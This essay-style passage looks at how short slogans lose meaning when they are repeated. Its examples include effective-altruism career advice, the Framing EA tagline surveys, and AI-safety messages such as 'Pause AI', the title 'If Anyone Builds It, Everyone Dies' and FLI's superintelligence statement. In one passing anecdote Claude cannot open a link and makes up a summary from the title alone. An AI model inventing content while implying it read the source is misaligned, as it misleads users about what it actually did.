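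The main example was earning to give. Its supporters had explained it in a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page master's thesis, but newspapers reduced it to headlines like "Join Wall Street. Save the world." CEA moved away from the mass media towards books, podcasts, academic work and in-person meetings. Vaughan doubted that clever framing alone would be enough.

The talent case shows a weakness in this approach. Vaughan counted research blogs among the high-fidelity channels, and Todd's argument appeared on what was more or less a research blog. The detail was lost when readers repeated the argument to each other, which no choice of channel can prevent. A small, slow-growing group would have more chances to correct mistakes but fewer people to fill the jobs.

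The model's author later added that some misunderstandings do much less harm than others, and that encouraging people to give effectively seemed a relatively low-risk idea to spread. A donor who half-understands the advice still gives money to a charity, while job seekers who half-understood "talent constrained" could lose weeks of work.

### Choosing and testing the words

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who wrote weekly roundups about Covid-19, often decides which five or so words he wants readers to take away from a post. In the comments on *You Get About Five Words*, he gave "Outside, social distance, wear mask" as his five words for Covid and "Modern large organizations are toxic" for a series on corporate life. He had chosen some of these while writing, but others had only been implicit. He thought the hard part was making building blocks that contain much more than five words but can be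 represented by five when necessary.

The Covid line stays more useful than the one about organisations when readers forget part of it, because someone who remembers only "outside" or "wear mask" still knows something useful to do. A reader who remembers that large organisations are toxic has a conclusion without the reasons, and may not know whether it applies to their own employer. Mowshowitz finds the method valuable, but he reported no test of what his readers remembered.

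In *Extrapolating from Five Words* (2023), Gordon Seidoh Worley tried a simple test for short phrases, asking a language model what a phrase implies before using it on people. He got the idea after asking Claude, Anthropic's language model, to summarise one of his posts from a link. Claude couldn't open the link, so it made up a summary from the title that wasn't far off.

Worley gave Claude the phrase "the problem of the criterion matters", which refers to an old puzzle in the theory of knowledge, and Claude read it roughly as he would expect a person to. When he changed "matters" to "important", Claude's reading changed too. He then asked Claude to compress the idea, and it suggested "uncertainty undermines knowledge", which he thought might be better than anything he had come up with. But when he had Claude expand that phrase, the result left out much of the original puzzle and added points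 he hadn't meant to make.

One commenter objected that Claude had seen "matters" and "important" in the same conversation, so it could contrast them, while a real reader sees only the final wording. Worley agreed about that comparison but said he had used new chats for the others. Another commenter thought a model would answer like an average internet writer. Worley replied that he could ask it to respond as a scientist, a conspiracy theorist or an ordinary member of the public. Someone then asked whether any study had shown that such answers match those of real people in each group, and nobody in the thread produced one.

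The test still seems worth the few minutes it takes, because it can catch bad readings the writer hasn't thought of, though it can't show how common they are. It would work better on new phrases than on old ones, since a current model's training data probably includes years of argument about "EA is talent constrained", including the misunderstanding the test is meant to find.

In the same discussion, Worley thought "wear a mask" was both too vague, because many people wore masks that did little, and too demanding, because people wore them outdoors and then took them off at home with visitors. He suggested "wear an N95 near people", which names a more protective type of mask. His version is five words long, but N95s were scarce at first, and people who couldn't get one might have worn nothing.

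*Framing EA* (Prasad and Moss, 2025) used surveys to test phrases that CEA was considering for its website. In the first survey, 1,453 American adults, weighted to match the population, rated each tagline from 1 to 5 on how much it made them want to learn about EA and how much it sounded like something they would support. Taglines containing "doing good better" scored consistently lower on both questions. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, and the taglines differed in other ways too.

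They therefore ran a second survey of 1,006 adults with two matched pairs of phrases. One pair compared "An evidence based way to do the most good" with "An evidence based way to do good better", and the other made the same comparison with "A framework for". "The most good" did clearly better in both pairs and on both questions. Moss found no significant differences by age, sex or student status. Changing the noun for EA mattered much less, though "philosophy" and "movement" did slightly better than alternatives like "project" and "research field".

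CEA had by then used the results in its 2025 website redesign, which *Revamped effectivealtruism.org* describes. The new tagline is "Find the best ways to help others". Visitors spend an average of about a minute on the landing page, so many probably leave with little more than the tagline.

David Manheim cited Raemon's essay in a comment on the study and warned against choosing a message for its immediate approval when the aim is a lasting change in how people think about charity. He was also uncomfortable with "the most good" as a goal. Moss replied that CEA had already picked the candidates for accuracy, and that a tagline is mainly meant to keep visitors reading the rest of the site, where they learn far more. That is a good defence of a website tagline, but a weaker one of a phrase that people repeat to friends who never visit the site.

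Another commenter thought "doing good better" was partly meant to restrain committed members, who sometimes push themselves to do the most good until they burn out and quit. If that's right, the more popular phrase may do more harm when people simplify it. We can't tell from the surveys, which measured how much people liked each phrase, not what they thought it meant they should do or how they would repeat it a week later. "EA is talent constrained" might have scored well on such a survey, since it is flattering to hear that a movement needs talented people.

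## Short demands in AI safety campaigns

Protesters have even less room than people who give career advice, because they have to fit a disputed policy onto a sign. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* (October 2023), the LessWrong user jacobjacob brought together Elmore, who organises protests for a pause in AI development, and Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Both took the dangers of AI seriously but felt differently about protesting. Miles had carried a sign that read "Careful Now", partly because he wasn't sure what else he could fit on it and fully endorse.

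### The case for "Pause AI"

Elmore argued that campaigning is closer to ordinary speech, where nobody qualifies every statement, than to science. "Pause AI" leaves open how long the pause should last and how anyone would enforce it, but she thought a demand could be true without being specific. She also expected listeners to take away a more general message than the policy itself, namely that AI is dangerous, that one solution is not to build it, and that they can realistically support this.

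In effect, Elmore was choosing a message that would stay roughly right even when people simplified or misunderstood it. She thought messages about alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want, were worse in this respect because people could take them to mean the opposite of what the speaker intended. Miles had similarly noticed that it is hard to tell AI companies that the technology is dangerous without also telling them how powerful it could be.

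Miles worried that people would take "Pause AI" to mean stopping all development and deployment, including of narrow systems that could save many lives. Elmore answered that she did mean development and deployment, or thought she did. That was roughly the reading he feared, so on this point they disagreed more about the policy than about the phrase.

He also felt it would be almost dishonest to shout for a policy that he thought had at least a 20% chance of making things worse. Later in the conversation he was convinced that a pause was better than no pause, but not that campaigning for one improved the world. Elmore knew a fellow organiser who was surer about the campaigning than about the pause. Both men could have carried the same sign. A sign that suits both views helps to fill a protest, but it gives little idea of which specific laws the protesters would accept.

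One participant brought up Raemon's essay and said that "Pause AI" leaves room for three more words, perhaps "PauseAI: but not sure". Elmore called this a terrible idea. Miles agreed that expressing general uncertainty was a waste of words and wanted to use them to specify which AI to pause, as in "Pause Frontier AI", "Pause AGI" or "Pause God-like AI". "Frontier" means the most advanced systems of the day, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most of what people can. Elmore wanted to avoid technical words and rather liked "God-like", except that some people think no AI could ever be like a god. She added that qualifiers can confuse people who basically have the right idea already. Miles replied that the disagreement might be about whether those people do have the right idea.

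Adding one word to "Pause AI" to make it "Pause Frontier AI" would address his worry about useful narrow systems, at least among people who know the term. But a commenter on the dialogue thought exempting narrow AI was dangerous, because a company could present a very capable system as technically narrow. Another commenter thought cruder messages would lose the support of machine learning researchers.

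Elmore had already tried a more specific demand in September 2023, when her protest at Meta's San Francisco office had the core message "Meta, don't share your model weights". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. She thought the message was simple, but the amount of confusion astonished her. Some people disliked the activist tone, and others found the message too technical. Someone on Twitter implied that she was racist, for supposedly claiming that foreign companies couldn't build models as powerful as Meta's. Raemon attributes lost nuance to bored listeners with limited working memory, but that doesn't fit this last reaction, because the critic paid enough attention to find an implication she hadn't intended.

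### Whether a condition fits in five words

In an EA Forum debate that same September, an anonymous contributor accepted Raemon's limit but argued against campaigns like Elmore's. The contributor wanted a conditional pause, which would start only when an AI system reached a set level of dangerous ability. For example, a company might have to stop once its system could do 80% of the steps involved in copying itself and surviving without human help, with 80% reliability. It could continue only after showing that the resulting risks wouldn't arise. An unconditional pause would start regardless of test results, such as a ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

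A conditional pause would give safety researchers more time with powerful models. The contributor also expected it to win wider support, because nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing. But it is harder to explain, and since "you get about five words", the contributor thought being even slightly simpler gave the unconditional version a big advantage.

The condition "Don't build dangerous AI" has only four words, but a threshold for "dangerous" won't fit. Without one, any company can agree with the slogan and say that its own systems aren't dangerous. It is much easier for outsiders to check whether a company has stopped than whether its systems are dangerous.

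The contributor expected the public to demand an unconditional pause for this reason, but worried more that public pressure would push companies toward safety work that looks good to the public. At the extreme, companies might replace their safety teams with compliance and public relations departments. Politicians would also be tempted to choose measures that look good, as they may have done when they banned plastic straws. The best alignment research is technical and hard to explain, so the public would have trouble rewarding it.

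A common reply is that a "bad cop" can build public pressure with a blunt demand, while a "good cop" uses that pressure to negotiate a more careful policy. The public then needs only a few words, because the negotiators handle the details. The contributor agreed that this had worked for other movements, but thought it worked only when the best policy was fairly clear, which isn't the case for AI alignment.

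That seems right about demands for better safety research, where even the negotiators disagree about what would help. It is less convincing about a demand to stop. A conditional pause would also have the problem the contributor raised, because companies would have good reason to favour tests their systems could pass. The contributor conceded that an unconditional pause is harder to game and that this might matter a lot in the long run.

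The bad cop can also make the good cop's job harder. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that he refused to sign it but was glad it existed, which he now considers a mistake. He writes that opponents have for years used the letter to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, claiming they must have wanted that pause or must want one now. Elmore had hoped listeners would keep the warning and be relaxed about the policy, but these opponents used the policy to dismiss the warning.

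### A book title in six words

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares chose an even blunter message for the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The book's full claim takes 36 words and covers only superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and with something like the present understanding of AI.

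*IABIED and Memetic Engineering*, a review on LessWrong, applied Raemon's essay to the book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The reviewer thought the title had to make two points, that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone and that it doesn't matter who builds it, and that six words was about as short as anyone could make this. The reviewer's one criticism was that "it" is ambiguous, but they saw no obvious fix, because most of the intended audience wouldn't know the abbreviation ASI (artificial superintelligence).

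"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" would still be six words long with "Superintelligence" in place of "It". Using "It" doesn't lower Raemon's word count, but it may spare readers an unfamiliar word. This fits a limit on chunks better than a limit on words, because an unfamiliar word may take up several chunks.

The reviewer also noticed that people can hardly identify the book, even to mock it, without repeating its message. People usually copy a title exactly, whereas most slogans change as they are retold. This made the reviewer uneasy, and they asked whether such a title is propaganda if its authors know that most of the people they hope to reach will see nothing else, even when the authors believe their case. The best answer the reviewer found was to do what the book does, which is to pack as much meaning as possible into the title and attach the argument for anyone willing to read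 it.

Raemon defended the title in *The title is reasonable*. He thought many critics didn't disagree with the full claim. It only covers superintelligence built with something like our present understanding of AI, so someone who expects people to understand AI far better by then can accept it. Raemon was less confident than the authors, putting the chance that everyone would die at about 60% and the chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe at about 80%. The authors write in their online resources that they didn't mean the title to convey complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

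This is a good defence of the authors' honesty, but someone who has only seen the title can't know about the limits. One commenter also doubted that the limits meant much. The commenter expected AI systems to have done a huge amount of research by the time anyone builds superintelligence, so that the techniques would no longer be today's. The commenter thought the authors meant the book's claim to cover this case, which would need more argument than they gave. Otherwise, the claim would leave out what the commenter considered the most likely path. Raemon accepted that people could reasonably disagree about how different the techniques would have to be, and thought this important enough to add to his post.

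Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, objected to the level of confidence. He thought a risk above 20% was much easier to defend than one above 98%, and enough to justify many of the same conclusions. Raemon considered a softer title, something like "If anyone builds it, everyone loses", and said "maybe". It is the same length and closer to his own estimates. But he pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares had already spent about eight years toning down their message, with results they thought were bad.

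Raemon's own four-word title, "The title is reasonable", had a similar problem. A commenter observed that it could mean either that the book's claim is reasonable or that it was reasonable to choose that title for the book. Raemon replied that readers should do a bit of work to find out what a title is claiming before they judge it, but his 2019 essay is about listeners who won't do that work.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

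In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) tried a different approach, a text short enough for people to repeat in full. *Statement on Superintelligence* is 30 words long. The first ten call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and the other 20 say the ban should last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports developing it. These conditions apply only to ending the ban, so it would start regardless of test results on current systems. But it is much narrower than "Pause AI" because companies could still build ordinary AI. FLI's website lists 71,390 signatures.

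Headlines dropped both conditions, including the one on FLI's own press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* on superintelligence. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describe the demand as a ban. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) describes it as an end. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) has a halt in the headline and a pause in the opening lines, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* uses "moratorium". Because a pause sounds temporary and an end sounds permanent, readers of different headlines could form quite different ideas of what the signatories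 want.

Readers who went past the headline usually saw more of the demand. Bloomberg Government gave the safety condition in its first sentence, and AFP gave both conditions in its second. Transformer and the Center for AI Safety quoted the demand in full. Journalists can easily copy a 30-word demand, unlike a book. It is also shorter than the messages in Carlson's chains, so it may survive at least one careful retelling. It probably wouldn't survive casual conversation nearly as well.

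Mowshowitz collected the arguments that followed. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, called the statement a "Stop AI" letter, although it is only about superintelligence. The policy analyst Dean Ball said he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". The requirement to wait for proof of safety worried him because he didn't see how existing research could continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who signed, had assumed that the condition was there to win over people like Ball.

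Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would have kept quiet. Still, the exchange shows that qualifiers can cause problems besides being hard to remember. "Never build it" is a moral position that people can admire or ignore. Once the statement specified when the ban would end, Ball could ask who would decide and by what test, and a 30-word statement was too short to include the answers.

Max Tegmark of FLI replied that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Both points seem fair. Tegmark's is strongest if the statement is mainly meant to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, which FLI says is its purpose. Ten words are enough for that, but a government would need a much longer text to enforce it.

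FLI released a poll of American adults alongside the statement. According to Mowshowitz, 64% agreed with its position and 5% supported the status quo, which leaves about 31% who chose neither. This is strong support for the idea, but the figures don't show how many of the 64% distinguish superintelligence from the chatbots they already use, or what they would give up to prevent it. Support doesn't guarantee a change in policy either. Polls after the 2023 letter found that most people favoured a pause, and Elmore remembers crying at the results because she felt she was no longer alone, but the companies went on training larger models.

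The narrower demand may have brought in some new supporters. In *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, a blogger explains why he and his wife signed the statement after holding off on earlier "pause AI" appeals. He still describes it as a call for a pause.

### "Shut it down" and "slow it down"

In 2025 Raemon compared two larger plans and argued that a global shutdown of advanced AI development was simpler than a controlled takeoff. In a controlled takeoff, governments would keep developing AI slowly, under mutual inspection, and use systems they could still control to help with safety research. Both plans start with a very difficult step, getting countries to agree to put their AI chips where others can inspect them. Raemon thought a shutdown would then take only two or three more steps, and saw no reason to think those would be especially hard for anyone who had got that far.

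"Controlled takeoff" is a word shorter than "Shut it down" but much harder to explain. A listener has to know what is taking off, who controls it and how fast it should go.

A commenter agreed that a shutdown was simpler but thought a controlled takeoff was much more achievable. Many experts don't think alignment is extremely hard. Most powerful politicians are over 50, and the commenter expected some of them to gamble on superintelligence because it might cure ageing before they died. Governments would also fear losing to a rival. The commenter therefore expected government projects to continue even under a treaty that banned private ones. Another commenter replied that most ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 5% risk of destroying the world for much better lives. The first agreed but said powerful people might accept far worse odds in private.

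Raemon asked why cheating should be a special problem for a shutdown when it and controlled takeoff depend on the same agreement about chips. A supporter of controlled takeoff answered that such agreements often broke down in war games, so a 30-year pause was risky. But the supporter wasn't sure that a shutdown would be harder to win support for. It might appeal more to people who dislike technology in general, while the controlled plan involved automating large parts of the economy. In that case, the simpler demand would win more public support but might not hold for as long.

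The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a detailed version of the slower route in July 2026. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China would make a deal to delay superintelligence until 2040, about ten years later than the group expects without one. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the advice as "slow everything down", though its next lines gave the 2040 date and said the aim was to get the world ready.

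In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz thought the summary wasn't technically wrong but could be misread in an obvious way. The problem is probably the word "everything", because the American economy grows explosively in the meantime under the plan. "Slow AI down" would have been just as short and more accurate.

Mowshowitz headed this passage "You Only Get Five Words", but he expected people to discuss five sentences:

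- slow down AI development
- make a deal with China to do it
- monitor the world's main sources of computing power
- let each side threaten to destroy the other's computing power if it cheats
- expect very rapid change anyway.

His list comes to 56 words, about as long as the first messages in Carlson's chains. He ranked the points by how much attention he thought each would get, with the slowdown first. A reader who remembers only the slowdown knows the aim but not the deal that makes it possible, and may imagine one country slowing down alone.

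Richard Ngo, who helped critique the plan before publication, suggested removing the dates so that people wouldn't fixate on 2040. Mowshowitz disagreed. He thought critics would then have mocked the plan for having no dates, and that people who read only the headline were never going to study the details. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, praised Plan A because he thought governments could carry it out partly or badly and still do some good. That robustness matters more than how well the summary survives retelling, since a government might adopt only the parts it finds easy.

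The shutdown camp has a longer version of its demand too. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, favours a route it calls "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments would first create the ability to shut down AI development and might later use it. This is easier to combine with a conditional pause than "Shut it down" suggests, because countries could agree to build the switch before they agreed on when to use it. "Build an AI off switch" would fit the first step into five words, though some listeners would picture a button on a machine rather than a treaty.
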